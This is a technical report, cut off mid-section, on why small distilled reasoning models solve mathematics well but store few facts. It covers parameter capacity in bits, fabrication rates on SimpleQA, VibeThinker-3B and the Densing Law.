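# Small Language Models That Reason Well but Know Little: Distillation, Knowledge Capacity and Fabrication

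## Reasoning skill, stored facts and the question of fabrication

A language model is a program that continues text. Developers build one by adjusting billions of numbers until it predicts well what comes next in an enormous body of writing, and in the process it learns grammar, habits of argument and many facts about the world. Large models hold more of all this but cost more to run, so developers put much work into small ones. Since early 2025, developers have become very good at teaching small models to reason, but the models' factual knowledge has not improved as much. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the smaller of those two models solves 91.7% of the problems from a hard school mathematics competition, but on a test of short, obscure factual questions it gets 6.7% right and 91.4% wrong.

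The model declined about 2% of those questions, though a model short of facts could have declined most of them. The worry is that a small model can learn a large model's way of arguing without its knowledge, and will then produce fluent arguments based on made-up facts.

### What a model stores and how it learns to reason

Each of the adjustable numbers in a model is a parameter, or weight. A model with "7 billion parameters" has 7 billion of these numbers, which together encode whatever it has absorbed about language, knowledge and reasoning, according to a guide from the University of New Mexico. The model has no separate table of facts that a developer could open and extend. In this report, "small" means much smaller than the model being imitated or compared, and mostly under 30 billion parameters. The gpt-oss-20b model has 20.9 billion parameters and runs on a machine with 16 GB of memory,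 while the largest open models have several hundred billion parameters or more. A model's parametric knowledge consists of the facts it can state from its weights alone, without a search engine or documents to consult.

A reasoning model writes out its thinking, called a reasoning trace, before it gives a final answer. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, includes part of a trace for a problem that asks for the sum of the real solutions of √(a − √(a + x)) = x. The model squares both sides, arrives at a fourth-degree polynomial, writes "Wait, wait", and goes back to the original equation to try again. On competition problems, gpt-oss-20b's traces average more than 20,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). A model computes each new token from all the text before it, so it can use the intermediate steps in the trace to work out later ones.

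Models come to write useful traces in two main ways, and many developers combine them.

In supervised fine-tuning, the developer takes questions with complete answers and adjusts the model's weights to make each token of those answers more probable. If a stronger model wrote the answers, this is a form of distillation, with the stronger model as teacher and the smaller one as student. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) recounts that DeepSeek fine-tuned existing models on R1's output, with no reinforcement learning on the students. These included four Qwen models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, which were trained on about 800,000 samples. DeepSeek reported that the students did better than small models it had tried to train directly with reinforcement learning.

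Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards needs no worked solutions, only questions whose answers a program can check. DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero in this manner. For each question the model writes 16 attempts, a program checks the final answers, and each attempt receives a reward *r*. The training algorithm then compares every attempt with its siblings:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

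Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right and earn 1, while the other 12 earn 0 (ignoring DeepSeek's additional reward for correct formatting). The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right attempt scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The update makes the tokens of the right attempts more probable and those of the wrong attempts less probable. If all 16 fail, they all earn the same reward, so the model learns nothing from the question. During training, R1-Zero's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 edition of the same competition.

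The reward in that scheme depends on the final answer and the format. DeepSeek deliberately put no constraint on the content of the reasoning, so a trace containing a false statement still gets the full reward if its final answer and format are correct.

R1-Zero's traces were hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek therefore began R1's training with thousands of readable examples, followed by reinforcement learning, another round of fine-tuning and a second round of reinforcement learning. Small models can also be trained with both methods. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *VibeThinker-3B*, describe a 3-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Sina Weibo that first learned to imitate several teacher traces per question and then trained against checkable answers in mathematics, code and science. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*,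 compare models trained with fine-tuning only, reinforcement learning only, and both, and find that factual accuracy does not change in the same direction for all three groups.

### Missing facts, false statements and hidden doubt

OpenAI calls gpt-oss's poor factual scores expected, because smaller models know less about the world and tend to hallucinate more. Those are two different things, and knowing less does not by itself produce false statements. Take an invented question: in what year did the lighthouse at Port Ellery switch to electric light? Say the true answer is 1931 and a small model never stored it. It might reply in any of these ways:

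- "I don't know when that lighthouse switched over."
- "Possibly 1924, but I'm guessing."
- "The lighthouse switched to electric light in 1924."

The model lacks the fact in all three cases. "I don't know" is an abstention and misinforms nobody. "Possibly 1924" gives a false date but warns the reader that it may be wrong. "In 1924" gives the same false date with no sign of doubt. This is fabrication, a false factual statement presented as true, which many sources call hallucination. A reasoning model can make it worse by supplying grounds. For example, it might invent a 1923 grant to the harbour board, add that such conversions usually took a year, and logically conclude that the date was 1924.

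*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), the OpenAI paper that introduced the SimpleQA test, includes results for two of that year's small commercial models. The two knew similarly little but behaved in nearly opposite ways. The last column below is calculated from the paper's figures.

| Model | Right | Declined | Wrong | Wrong, as a share of questions not got right |
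|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 5.1% | 75.3% | 19.6% | 21% |
| GPT-4o mini | 8.6% | 0.9% | 90.5% | 99% |

The "Wrong" column is the overall error rate, the percentage of all questions that a model answered wrongly. It depends on both how much a model knows and how readily it guesses, because a model that knows more has fewer chances to be wrong. The last column is the conditional fabrication rate, the percentage of questions a model failed to get right where it gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining. GPT-4o mini knew slightly more than Haiku, but its conditional fabrication rate was almost five times as high.

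Neither rate distinguishes hedged answers from unhedged ones. Under the SimpleQA grading rules, an answer is incorrect if it contradicts the truth, "even if the contradiction is hedged", so a wrong answer such as "Possibly 1924, but I'm guessing" counts the same as "1924".

A model can also give a wrong answer when it has stored the relevant facts. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) asked models questions that required comparing several candidates, and separately asked about the individual facts involved. Many errors occurred even when the model had answered the separate questions correctly, which means it had stored the facts but failed to use them.

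A model's doubt is usually measured by its calibration, the agreement between how confident it is and how often it is right. If a well-calibrated model gives a set of answers at 75% confidence, three quarters of them are correct. Wei and colleagues measured calibration by asking models to state their confidence as a percentage, and also by asking the same question 100 times and counting how often the most common answer came back. Larger models were better calibrated than smaller ones in the same family on both measures, but all of them overstated their confidence when asked for a percentage. The tone of a reply is a much poorer guide, because training rewards a plausible continuation of the text, as the textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) points out, and when the model doesn't know the answer, the most probable continuation still sounds fluent and confident.

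### The tests

Four tests come up again and again in this literature, one of mathematics, one of science and two of plain factual recall.

AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is the school competition on which gpt-oss-20b did so well. The Mathematical Association of America sets 15 questions to be answered in three hours. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program can easily mark it. There are two versions a year, so a year's edition usually means 30 problems. Vals AI, a company that evaluates models, reports on its *AIME* page that the median human score is 4 to 6 out of 15 and the best model's is 98%. Vals has stopped running the test on new models because the best score is already so high.

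GPQA Diamond is the hardest 198 questions from a set of 448 in graduate-level biology, physics and chemistry. Each has four options, so blind guessing scores 25%. On the full set, *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that specialists in the relevant field scored 65% and skilled outsiders 34%, even with the open web and more than half an hour per question on average. Sources differ on how far the test measures stored knowledge. Xu and colleagues treat it as knowledge-heavy, whereas Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* page describes questions that call for understanding and reasoning over recall. One sample item gives the lifetimes of two quantum states and asks which energy difference would let a physicist tell them apart. Answering it requires remembering the uncertainty relation and then doing the arithmetic, so a low score could come from a failure at either. Many models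 score near the top here too. The best score on Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* is 96.3%, and a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model reaches 88.9% in Vals AI's runs.

The 6.7% comes from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short questions that each have a single undisputed answer, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno). A grader marks each reply correct, incorrect or not attempted. The question writers kept only questions that at least one of four responses from OpenAI's models got wrong. The test therefore leans heavily towards facts that rarely appear in training text, and a score of 6.7% does not mean that a model can't answer 93% of what people ask. Wei and colleagues estimated that around 3% of the questions are faulty. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) later cut the set to 1,000 questions to remove wrong labels and duplicates and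 to even out the spread of topics.

TriviaQA is older and easier than SimpleQA. *TriviaQA* (Joshi, Choi and colleagues, 2017) collected about 95,000 questions from 14 trivia and quiz-league websites; one question is which 1961 commando film drew on the Dodecanese Campaign (*The Guns of Navarone*). It was meant as a reading test and supplied documents containing the answers, but researchers who study parametric knowledge leave the documents out. Before any reasoning training, the 14-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-14B answered 64.3% of TriviaQA correctly and 5.1% of SimpleQA in the runs by Yao and colleagues.

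### The hypothesis in four parts

The suspicion that small reasoning models draw conclusions from invented facts combines four claims, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the next.

1. Reasoning needs fewer parameters than facts do.
2. Distillation passes on the teacher's reasoning but not its facts.
3. The student fabricates more as a result.
4. The student cannot tell when it is doing so.

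Xu and colleagues state the claim about parameters most explicitly. They propose that checkable reasoning compresses into a small reusable core because search, error correction and the chaining of steps work the same way across problems, while open-domain knowledge needs room for each additional fact. Their 3-billion-parameter model scores 94.3 on AIME 2026, about the same as the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek V3.2 (94.2), but on GPQA Diamond it scores 70.2 to DeepSeek's 82.4. These results fit the proposal but don't establish it. In the same comparison, Qwen3.5-4B, which is only slightly larger than Xu and colleagues' model, scores 76.2 on GPQA Diamond despite doing worse at mathematics, so size can't account for the whole GPQA gap. Training data presumably matters as well.

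Finding out what distillation passes on requires testing a student model on the same factual questions before and after distillation. The student might gain no facts, or it might lose some it had, which would be a more serious defect. It probably gains a few, since teachers mention facts in their traces.

A claim that a distilled model fabricates more needs a stated baseline. A student will usually make more factual errors than its teacher simply because it knows less, so distillation need not be the cause. The informative comparison is again with the same student before distillation, and it has to count abstentions. Yao and colleagues report accuracy and interpret a drop as more hallucination, but accuracy also drops when a model becomes more willing to say that it does not know. Claude 3 Haiku, for example, knows very few facts but declines to answer most of the questions.

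*Evolve* (2026), which describes a system that keeps facts in a store outside the model, provides some evidence for the last claim. It reports that a 2-billion-parameter model answered 28% of 250 general-knowledge and academic questions wrongly without refusing or hedging. This shows that the model can be wrong without signalling doubt, but not that it is unable to distinguish stored answers from made-up ones. Its internal activity might differ between the two even if its replies don't show it. Yao and colleagues look for such a difference by trying to read uncertainty from a model's internal states. If the signal exists, training might get the model to express it in its replies, and if it doesn't, the doubt or the missing fact will have to come from outside the model.

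## How many facts fit in a model's weights

A small model can store fewer facts than a large one, and researchers measure this capacity in bits. One bit is enough to record the answer to a yes-or-no question. Identifying one of eight equally likely items takes three bits, and identifying one of *n* takes log₂ *n*. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) estimates that a founding year takes about 9 bits, since an organisation could plausibly date from any of some 500 years between 1500 and 2025. Better reasoning can't reduce that number, because the exact year doesn't follow from other facts stored in the model.

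Experiments with invented facts suggest that a model can store about 2 bits of factual information per parameter. Real small models store far less than this, and the main reason seems to be how facts appear during training.

### Measuring capacity with invented people

Nobody knows exactly which facts a web-sized training set contains or how often each one appears. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, therefore invented their own. A program makes up as many people as the experiment needs, gives each a name from 160 million possibilities, and picks the rest of the record at random:

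- a birth date, from 67,200 possibilities (16.0 bits)
- a birth city, from 200 (7.6 bits)
- a university, from 300 (8.2 bits)
- a major, from 100 (6.6 bits)
- an employer, from 263 (8.0 bits)
- a pronoun, from 2 (1 bit)

Before rounding, this adds up to 47.6 bits per person. The biographies also mention the city where the person works, but this adds no information because the employer determines the city. In a set of one million people, each name adds log₂(160 million / 1 million), or about 7.3 bits, which brings the total to roughly 55 bits per person.

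The program turns each record into six English sentences, such as "Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996". It chooses among 50 templates for each attribute and shuffles the sentences. The models start from random weights and train only on these sentences.

Allen-Zhu and Li measure how much a model has learned by the probability it gives to the right values. If there are 300 possible universities, a model that has learned nothing about which one a person attended gives the right one a probability of 1/300. If training raises this to 1/4, the model has in effect narrowed 300 options down to 4, so it has stored log₂(300/4) = 6.2 of the log₂(300) = 8.2 bits needed to identify the university.

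Developers usually track such probabilities through the loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability a model gives to the correct token. The average loss over a whole text would mislead here, because it includes phrases like "was born on" that contain no facts. Allen-Zhu and Li add up the loss on names and values only, and calculate the bits per parameter as

$$R = \frac{N \log_2 \dfrac{N_0}{e^{p_1}} + N \log_2 \dfrac{S_0}{e^{p_2}}}{P}$$

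*N* is the number of people in the set, and *N*₀ is the number of possible names (160 million). *S*₀ is the number of possible attribute combinations (about 2 to the power 47.6), and *P* is the number of parameters. The average loss is *p*₁ on a name and *p*₂ on a person's combined values. A perfect model has a *p*₂ of zero. Its *p*₁ is ln *N*, because the lowest average loss on a name comes from giving each of the *N* people an equal chance.

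The numerator is a lower bound on the information in the weights, by a counting argument. If a model can reproduce whichever of 1,000 different datasets it was trained on, its weights must have at least 1,000 possible settings, one for each dataset. Likewise, perfect recall of *B* random bits requires at least 2 to the power *B* settings, which means at least *B* bits of storage. When recall is imperfect, the formula subtracts the missing information, as measured by the loss.

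Allen-Zhu and Li trained models with 1 million to 500 million parameters on biographies of 10,000 to 10 million people. The models' peak capacity was 2 bits of knowledge per parameter or slightly above, and none exceeded 2.3. Depth and width made little difference. When a dataset needed no more than 1.8 bits per parameter, the models learned it almost perfectly. The peak stayed at 2 or above when random ID strings of many lengths replaced the biographies. Applying the figure to a 7-billion-parameter model is an extrapolation, since the largest models tested were about one-fourteenth that size.

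A model might continue a biography word for word and still fail to answer a question about it. To check for this, Allen-Zhu and Li fine-tuned their models on questions about half of the people and tested them on the other half. The models could use most of their stored knowledge to answer the questions. Only models filled to capacity did noticeably worse, with accuracy about 1.2 times lower.

### What raises or lowers the figure

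The 2-bit figure applies when each fact comes up 1,000 times in training. A single pass over the data can provide that many repetitions, because a large collection of web pages can contain a famous fact a million times in different words. The table shows how capacity changed when Allen-Zhu and Li varied the number of repetitions and other conditions. They report the mixture-of-experts and junk-text results as reduction factors, which the table applies to the matching baseline.

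| Training and storage | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|
| 1,000 exposures, 16-bit weights | about 2 |
| The same, compressed to 8 bits after training | about 2 |
| The same, compressed to 4 bits after training | about 0.7 |
| 1,000 exposures, mixture of 32 experts | about 1.5 |
| 100 exposures | about 1 |
| 100 exposures, with junk as seven eighths of the text | about 0.05 |
| The same, with a tag on the useful text | about 0.5 |

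Quantization compresses a model by storing each weight in fewer bits. In Allen-Zhu and Li's tests, going from 16 bits to 8 caused no measurable loss of stored knowledge, but models cut to 4 bits lost more than half of it. This matters for small models because people often run them in 4-bit versions on their own machines. Allen-Zhu and Li used a single compression package on models that had finished training, and they suggest that good 4-bit models may need the compression built into training. A model storing less than its capacity would presumably lose less than the full ones they tested.

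A mixture-of-experts model divides parts of each layer into many blocks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. The version with 32 experts used only 8.8% of its parameters for each token, but its capacity per parameter, counting all parameters, fell by only a factor of 1.3. The number of facts a model can store therefore depends mainly on its total parameter count, while the active count determines how much computing each token takes. Li finds the same pattern among released models.

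Low-quality text had the largest effect. In this experiment, one eighth of the tokens came from biographies that the model saw 100 times each. The rest came from a pool of 100 million other people, so large that most of them never came up. The model learned almost nothing about these people, but its capacity for the useful biographies fell by a factor of 20. When the model saw each useful biography 1,000 times, capacity recovered to within a factor of 1.3 of the result for 100 exposures without junk. This suggests that junk mainly slows the learning of useful facts rather than permanently filling the weights. Highly repetitive filler about only 1,000 people did no harm.

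Adding a special token to the start of every useful biography reduced the loss from twentyfold to twofold. With junk in the training data, 300 exposures to tagged text worked as well as 100 exposures to untagged text had without junk. Nothing in the training setup identified the tag as a mark of quality, so the model must have learned by itself that tagged text was worth storing. Allen-Zhu and Li compare the tag to putting "wikipedia.org" in front of every Wikipedia paragraph, which a developer could easily do with real training data.

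### Why another method gives 3.6 bits

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, estimate a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter for models of the same general design. They trained on random strings of 64 tokens, each drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carries 11 bits and each string 704 bits. They measured memorization as the original length of the data minus its length after the best compression that the trained model allows. For example, if a model gives every correct token a probability of 1/2, each token takes 1 bit to encode instead of 11, so the model has memorized 10 bits per token. As the dataset grew, the total number of memorized bits rose and then levelled off, and they took this plateau as the capacity.

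A model may complete "2 to the power 100 equals" correctly because it has seen the answer or because it can multiply. Morris and colleagues call information about the particular training examples "unintended memorization" and what the model has learned about the underlying process generalization. To separate the two in ordinary text, they subtract whatever a reference model trained on much more data could also predict. Random strings don't need this correction because they have no pattern to generalize from.

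The two studies therefore count different things. Allen-Zhu and Li count only names and values, although their models also have to learn the sentence templates and how to find a value from a name in any of 50 wordings. Morris and colleagues count every token, and their models only have to continue a string from its beginning. The extra demands of the biographies probably explain much of the gap, but neither group tested this. Numerical precision explains little of the gap, since Morris and colleagues found that doubling the precision of the weights during training, from 16 to 32 bits, raised capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

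Longer training is another possible explanation for the higher figure of 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues found. In their setup, each string has come up more than 50,000 times at the point where a 6.9-million-parameter model is full, against 1,000 exposures for the biographies. But in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) allowed up to 40,000 exposures per fact and did not get close to 3.6. They trained one-layer models on random triples such as (Paris, capital of, France) and looked for the smallest model that got every triple right. Counting all parameters, the six largest datasets gave 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter, with signs of levelling off. The models were tiny and the datasets had at most 49,920 facts, so the results are only weak direct evidence about models with billions of parameters. They do make it less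 likely that longer training alone would raise factual storage to 3.6 bits, and 2 bits is the better figure for facts that a model must look up by name.

### From bits to facts

At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 3 billion parameters holds about 6 billion bits. It could store 667 million founding years at 9 bits each, or 126 million of Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies, which take 47.6 bits each without the name. A fuller record of a person, company or place might take 500 bits (a round number chosen for illustration), and the model could hold 12 million of those.

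Fewer exposures and worse data bring all of these numbers down:

| What a 3-billion-parameter model could hold | 1,000 exposures | 100 exposures | 100 exposures, mostly junk text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total bits | 6 billion | 3 billion | 150 million |
| Founding years (9 bits) | 667 million | 333 million | 17 million |
| Short biographies (47.6 bits) | 126 million | 63 million | 3.2 million |
| Fuller records (500 bits) | 12 million | 6 million | 300,000 |

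These are upper limits. The 9 bits cover only the year, but a model that stores founding years for 667 million organisations must also tell those organisations apart. The calculation also leaves no parameters for anything else, including grammar and reasoning.

### Estimates from real facts

Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models*, measured capacity with real facts from a table of ten million companies and the open database Wikidata. They defined a model's capacity as the size of the largest set of facts it could memorize, meaning that it reproduced at least 95% of them exactly. Capacity grew in proportion to size for models of up to 500 million parameters. Extrapolating from this trend, they estimated that a model would need 1,000 billion parameters and 100 passes over the data to memorize all 15 billion facts in Wikidata.

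This is about 67 parameters per fact. At that rate, a 3-billion-parameter model would hold about 45 million Wikidata facts, far fewer than the 333 million founding years in the table above. The number is lower partly because many Wikidata facts take more than 9 bits and involve names that the model must also learn. The training was probably inefficient too. Lu and colleagues found that capacity kept rising until about 1,000 passes, and Basareh and colleagues criticize the estimate for relying on short runs with only partly tuned settings. The estimate of 1,000 billion parameters is therefore probably too high, but even a tenth of that is far more than a small model has.

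Basareh and colleagues dispute that capacity grows in proportion to size. In their experiments, the width a model needs rises only with the logarithm of the number of facts, which would let a slightly wider model store many more facts. But every new person or place also adds a row to the model's embedding table, which holds a list of numbers for each token. In their largest experiment, this table contained 99% of all parameters. The logarithmic relationship covers only the remaining 1%, so it doesn't show that a small model could store much more than 2 bits per parameter.

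Lu and colleagues also reported that models store "A is the parent of B" and the reverse statement as if the two were unrelated, and so store the same information twice. But Basareh and colleagues found that, with more thorough tuning, their models needed less room when relations were symmetric or when one fact followed from two others. The saving disappeared when they tuned only the learning rate and batch size. Whether a model wastes space on redundant facts therefore seems to depend on how well its developers trained it.

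How often a fact appears in the training data matters at least as much as its size in bits. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, searched the training data of several open models for documents that mention both the subject of a trivia question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for the question of where Dante was born. The 176-billion-parameter model BLOOM correctly answered about 25% of TriviaQA questions with around 10 such documents, and more than 55% of those with 10,000.

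People given the background text did best on the rare questions, which suggests that these questions aren't inherently harder. To test the cause directly, Kandpal and colleagues trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents, but barely changed on those with few, because the original model had already failed most of them.

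The paper's most quoted result extrapolates from BLOOM's accuracy on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, which rose by a steady amount with each tenfold increase in model size. If that trend continued, matching human accuracy would take over 10¹⁸ parameters according to the main text, or 10¹⁵ according to the introduction. Both numbers are so far outside the measured range that they show little more than how slowly accuracy improves with size.

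Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) did a similar analysis in *Predictable Confabulations*, with newer models and a different task. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and checked whether the works existed. Among 16 models from four families, model size and the number of publications on the topic together explained 60% of the variation in quality. The largest model tested, DeepSeek V4 Pro with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 out of 1 on climate change but 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas. By their formula, a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to score 0.90 on the rural topic. Kandpal and colleagues' figure is much higher, but the two can't be compared directly because the tasks and targets differ. Both studies find that model size and frequency each matter, and that gaining rare facts through size alone takes a very large increase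 in size.

The small models mostly recalled highly cited papers. The real papers that Llama 3.1 8B recalled had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version. When they couldn't recall a real paper, some small models produced formulaic references. Qwen3 8B used only 62 different first-author surnames in 236 references, and "Smith" appeared under all 24 topics.

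The number of facts a model stores grows in proportion to its size, but its accuracy grows only with the logarithm of its size. Li explains this by how often facts appear. A few appear constantly and a huge number hardly ever, and a bigger model also stores rarer ones. Each step toward rarer facts adds more of them than the last, but accuracy rises only modestly on a test that samples all levels of rarity.

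### Why real models know far less than they could hold

Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a model can store 2 bits per parameter. A 7-billion-parameter model could then store 14 billion bits, which they believe is more than English Wikipedia and all English textbooks contain. They put Wikipedia at 4.5 billion words and the textbooks at no more than 16 billion, assuming 100,000 books of 160,000 words each. For all 20.5 billion words to fit, each can carry at most about 0.7 bits of knowledge on average. Allen-Zhu and Li did not measure the knowledge per word, so their comparison is a reasonable guess about orders of magnitude.

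Even if the guess is several times too low, real models do far worse than it implies. Qwen3.5 9B, which is larger than the model in the example, misses most expert questions. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b should have room for tens of billions of bits, and the answers to all 4,326 SimpleQA questions would take up only about 216,000 bits, at a generous 50 bits each. Yet the model got only 6.7% of them right.

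The capacity limit does matter for a developer who wants a model to store every fact. Even at 9 bits each, Wikidata's 15 billion facts would take up 135 billion bits, nearly ten times the capacity of a 7-billion-parameter model. For the smaller body of facts in textbooks and encyclopedias, a model reaches other limits before it runs out of capacity.

Exposure is probably the most important factor. Lu and colleagues found that their models could memorize almost nothing accurately with fewer than about 35 passes, but developers typically train on most pre-training text only once. A fact must therefore appear in many different documents, and specialist facts often don't. Kandpal and colleagues' document counts overstate exposure, because only a third of a sample of 300 matching documents contained enough information to answer the question. At that rate, 100 relevant documents might mean about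 33 real exposures. Larger models can also memorize a passage after fewer repetitions, according to the research that *FictionalQA* (2025) reviews. This helps explain why larger models recall more facts even when a smaller one has room for them in principle.

Models also forget facts they have learned. In one of Lu and colleagues' experiments, a model learned who wrote 76% of a set of books, but could recall none of these facts after further training on the longitudes of companies. The effect should be milder in pre-training, which mixes its material much more evenly. Still, *Position* (2026), which argues for studying models throughout training, cites evidence that they gradually lose earlier material unless it comes up again. A model may therefore lose a fact by the end of training if it appeared only a few times early on.

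Facts share a model's limited capacity with everything else it learns from the training data. Morris and colleagues mention an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 7 terabytes of text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, its weights can hold 3.6 gigabytes, roughly one two-thousandth of that. The model therefore can't memorize most of the text, and what it does memorize includes style, stock phrases, computer code and product listings as well as useful facts. Learning skills also uses capacity. When Lu and colleagues trained a model on facts and on judging the sentiment of product reviews together, it memorized fewer facts than when trained on the facts alone. Developers can influence how capacity is used by choosing their data, and *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (2026) cites research in which removing part of the training data made better use of limited capacity.

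A model may store a fact and still not produce it when asked. Allen-Zhu and Li trained some models on biographies that used one wording per person, repeated 1,000 times. The models held almost as many bits as before, but after fine-tuning on questions about some of the people, they could answer almost none about the others. Varying the wording avoids this problem and takes up little extra capacity. When the researchers had Llama 2 write 40 versions of each biography, capacity stayed close to 2 bits per parameter. A developer who knows which facts a small model will need could therefore have them rewritten many times and repeat them often, but most obscure facts on the web don't appear that often or in that many wordings.

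## Why reasoning fits in fewer parameters than facts

A person who knows long multiplication can find the product of any of the 81 million pairs of four-digit numbers. They only have to remember the products of single digits and the rules for carrying and lining up columns. But someone who has memorized the founding years of 10,000 universities still has to look up the year for any other university, because the years they know give at best a rough idea of the century.

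The same contrast should apply to language models. Li divides a model's parameters into three shares, for facts, procedures and language. Better training can shrink the shares for procedures and language, since a model may learn to do the same work with fewer parameters, but storing an arbitrary fact always takes as many bits as are needed to identify it. The division is only conceptual. Li doesn't measure the shares, and a single weight may well serve more than one purpose.

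The contrast between facts and procedures is only partial. Some facts are partly predictable (European capitals tend to be large cities), and procedures need facts to work on. A model can't apply Fermat's little theorem if it never learned it. But school math competitions use perhaps a few hundred such results, and these appear so often in training text that even a small model will have been trained on each of them many times.

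### VibeThinker-3B

Xu and colleagues call their version of this contrast, in which reasoning compresses and knowledge doesn't, the Parametric Compression-Coverage Hypothesis. Their evidence is their own model, VibeThinker-3B. They started from Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, an existing model specialised in code, and left its architecture alone. All of the improvement came from further training, in five stages:

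1. **Broad fine-tuning.** They took questions with reliable answers or tests, rewrote them into new ones, and had strong teacher models solve each several times. They kept several different correct solutions per question, and the model went through the whole collection five times.
2. **Fine-tuning on hard problems.** The model made two more passes over long traces, of at least 5,000 tokens. These covered only problems that the team's earlier 1.5-billion-parameter model had failed in at least six of eight attempts.
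3. **Reinforcement learning** on mathematics, then code, then science. The algorithm gives most weight to questions that the model gets right about half the time. Late in the mathematics stage, shorter correct answers earn slightly more than longer ones.
4. **Self-distillation.** The team collected correct traces from the model as it stood after each part of stage 3, and fine-tuned a single model on them. They favoured traces that this model did not yet find predictable.
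5. **Reinforcement learning on following instructions,** such as requirements about format and length.

Almost all of this training is practice at procedures. The science questions may teach a few facts, but no stage is designed to add any. Raschka points out in *VibeThinker-3B and the Strength of Post-Training* that the team did not run controlled comparisons for every stage, so it is unclear how much each one contributed.

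The table gives percentages from Xu and colleagues' comparison. LiveCodeBench is a set of programming problems scored by running the submitted code.

| Model | Parameters | AIME 2026 | LiveCodeBench v6 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VibeThinker-3B | 3 billion | 94.3 | 80.2 | 70.2 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 4 billion | 84.0 | 62.0 | 76.2 |
| Phi4-Reasoning-Plus | 14 billion | 73.6 | 56.8 | 81.9 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 20 billion | 90.2 | 61.0 | 71.5 |
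| DeepSeek V3.2 | 671 billion | 94.2 | 80.8 | 82.4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1 trillion | 93.3 | 85.0 | 87.6 |

VibeThinker-3B keeps up with DeepSeek V3.2, a model more than 200 times its size, in mathematics and code. On GPQA Diamond, it falls behind all the leading models in the comparison, which score between 80.1 and 91.9. Xu and colleagues attribute this gap to missing knowledge.

The mathematics and code scores support the first half of the hypothesis well, but the GPQA scores are much weaker support for the second half. Phi4-Reasoning-Plus, with 14 billion parameters, scores slightly higher on GPQA than the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek R1 (81.0 for its May 2025 version), so a model doesn't need hundreds of billions of parameters to do well on this test. VibeThinker's low score may be partly because it started from a model specialised in code, which has presumably read less science than a general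 one. A test of plain recall such as SimpleQA would have given stronger evidence, but Xu and colleagues didn't include one.

When given more computing time, the model writes 32 attempts at each problem, extracts five key claims from each attempt and tries to refute them, then chooses the answer with the most reliable support. This halved the errors on AIME 2026, from 5.7% to 2.9%, but removed only about a tenth of the errors on GPQA, from 29.8% to 27.1%. Missing facts would explain the difference, because the model can't reliably check a claim if it lacks the relevant information. Difficulty could also explain it, since the same procedure removed only 18% of the errors on IMO-AnswerBench, a set of 400 problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad.

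The high scores could also come partly from contamination, meaning that the model saw the test problems, or close variants of them, in training. The AIME 2026 problems had been public for months when Xu and colleagues published. They removed training samples that shared word sequences with the tests, but this kind of filter misses reworded problems, and their own pipeline generates many reworded problems.

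Their best evidence against memorization is a trial on programming contests held between 25 April and 31 May 2026, a few weeks before publication. The model tried each of 32 problems four times, and its first submission passed all the hidden tests in 123 of the 128 tries. Memorized solutions are unlikely to explain that result. The contests reward a narrow skill, though, and Claude Opus 4.6, a far more capable model in general, passed only 111. Raschka adds that the scores for other models come from a mixture of company reports and public leaderboards, so small differences in the table mean little.

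### The Densing Law

VibeThinker-3B continues a longer trend of small models catching up with larger, older ones. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, measured how quickly this happens. They define a model's capability density as

$$\rho = \frac{\hat{N}}{N}$$

*N* is the number of parameters in the model, and *N̂* is the number a reference model would need to get the same score. If a model with 3 billion parameters scores as well as a reference model with 12 billion, its density is 12/3 = 4.

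To find *N̂*, Xiao and colleagues trained six small reference models and fitted a curve for how the loss on test answers falls as models grow. They added larger open models to fit a second curve for how test scores depend on that loss, then used both curves to work backwards from score to size. Among 29 open models, the highest density at any given time doubled about every 3.3 months. MiniCPM-1-2.4B, released four months after Mistral-7B, roughly matched it with 35% of the parameters.

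Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that the result depends on the tests. They used five: one of logic puzzles and similar tasks, one of mathematics, two of programming, and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many school and university subjects. Only MMLU relies heavily on knowledge, so the Densing Law is mainly a finding about skills and does not show whether small models are catching up on facts.

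### Testing the law on facts

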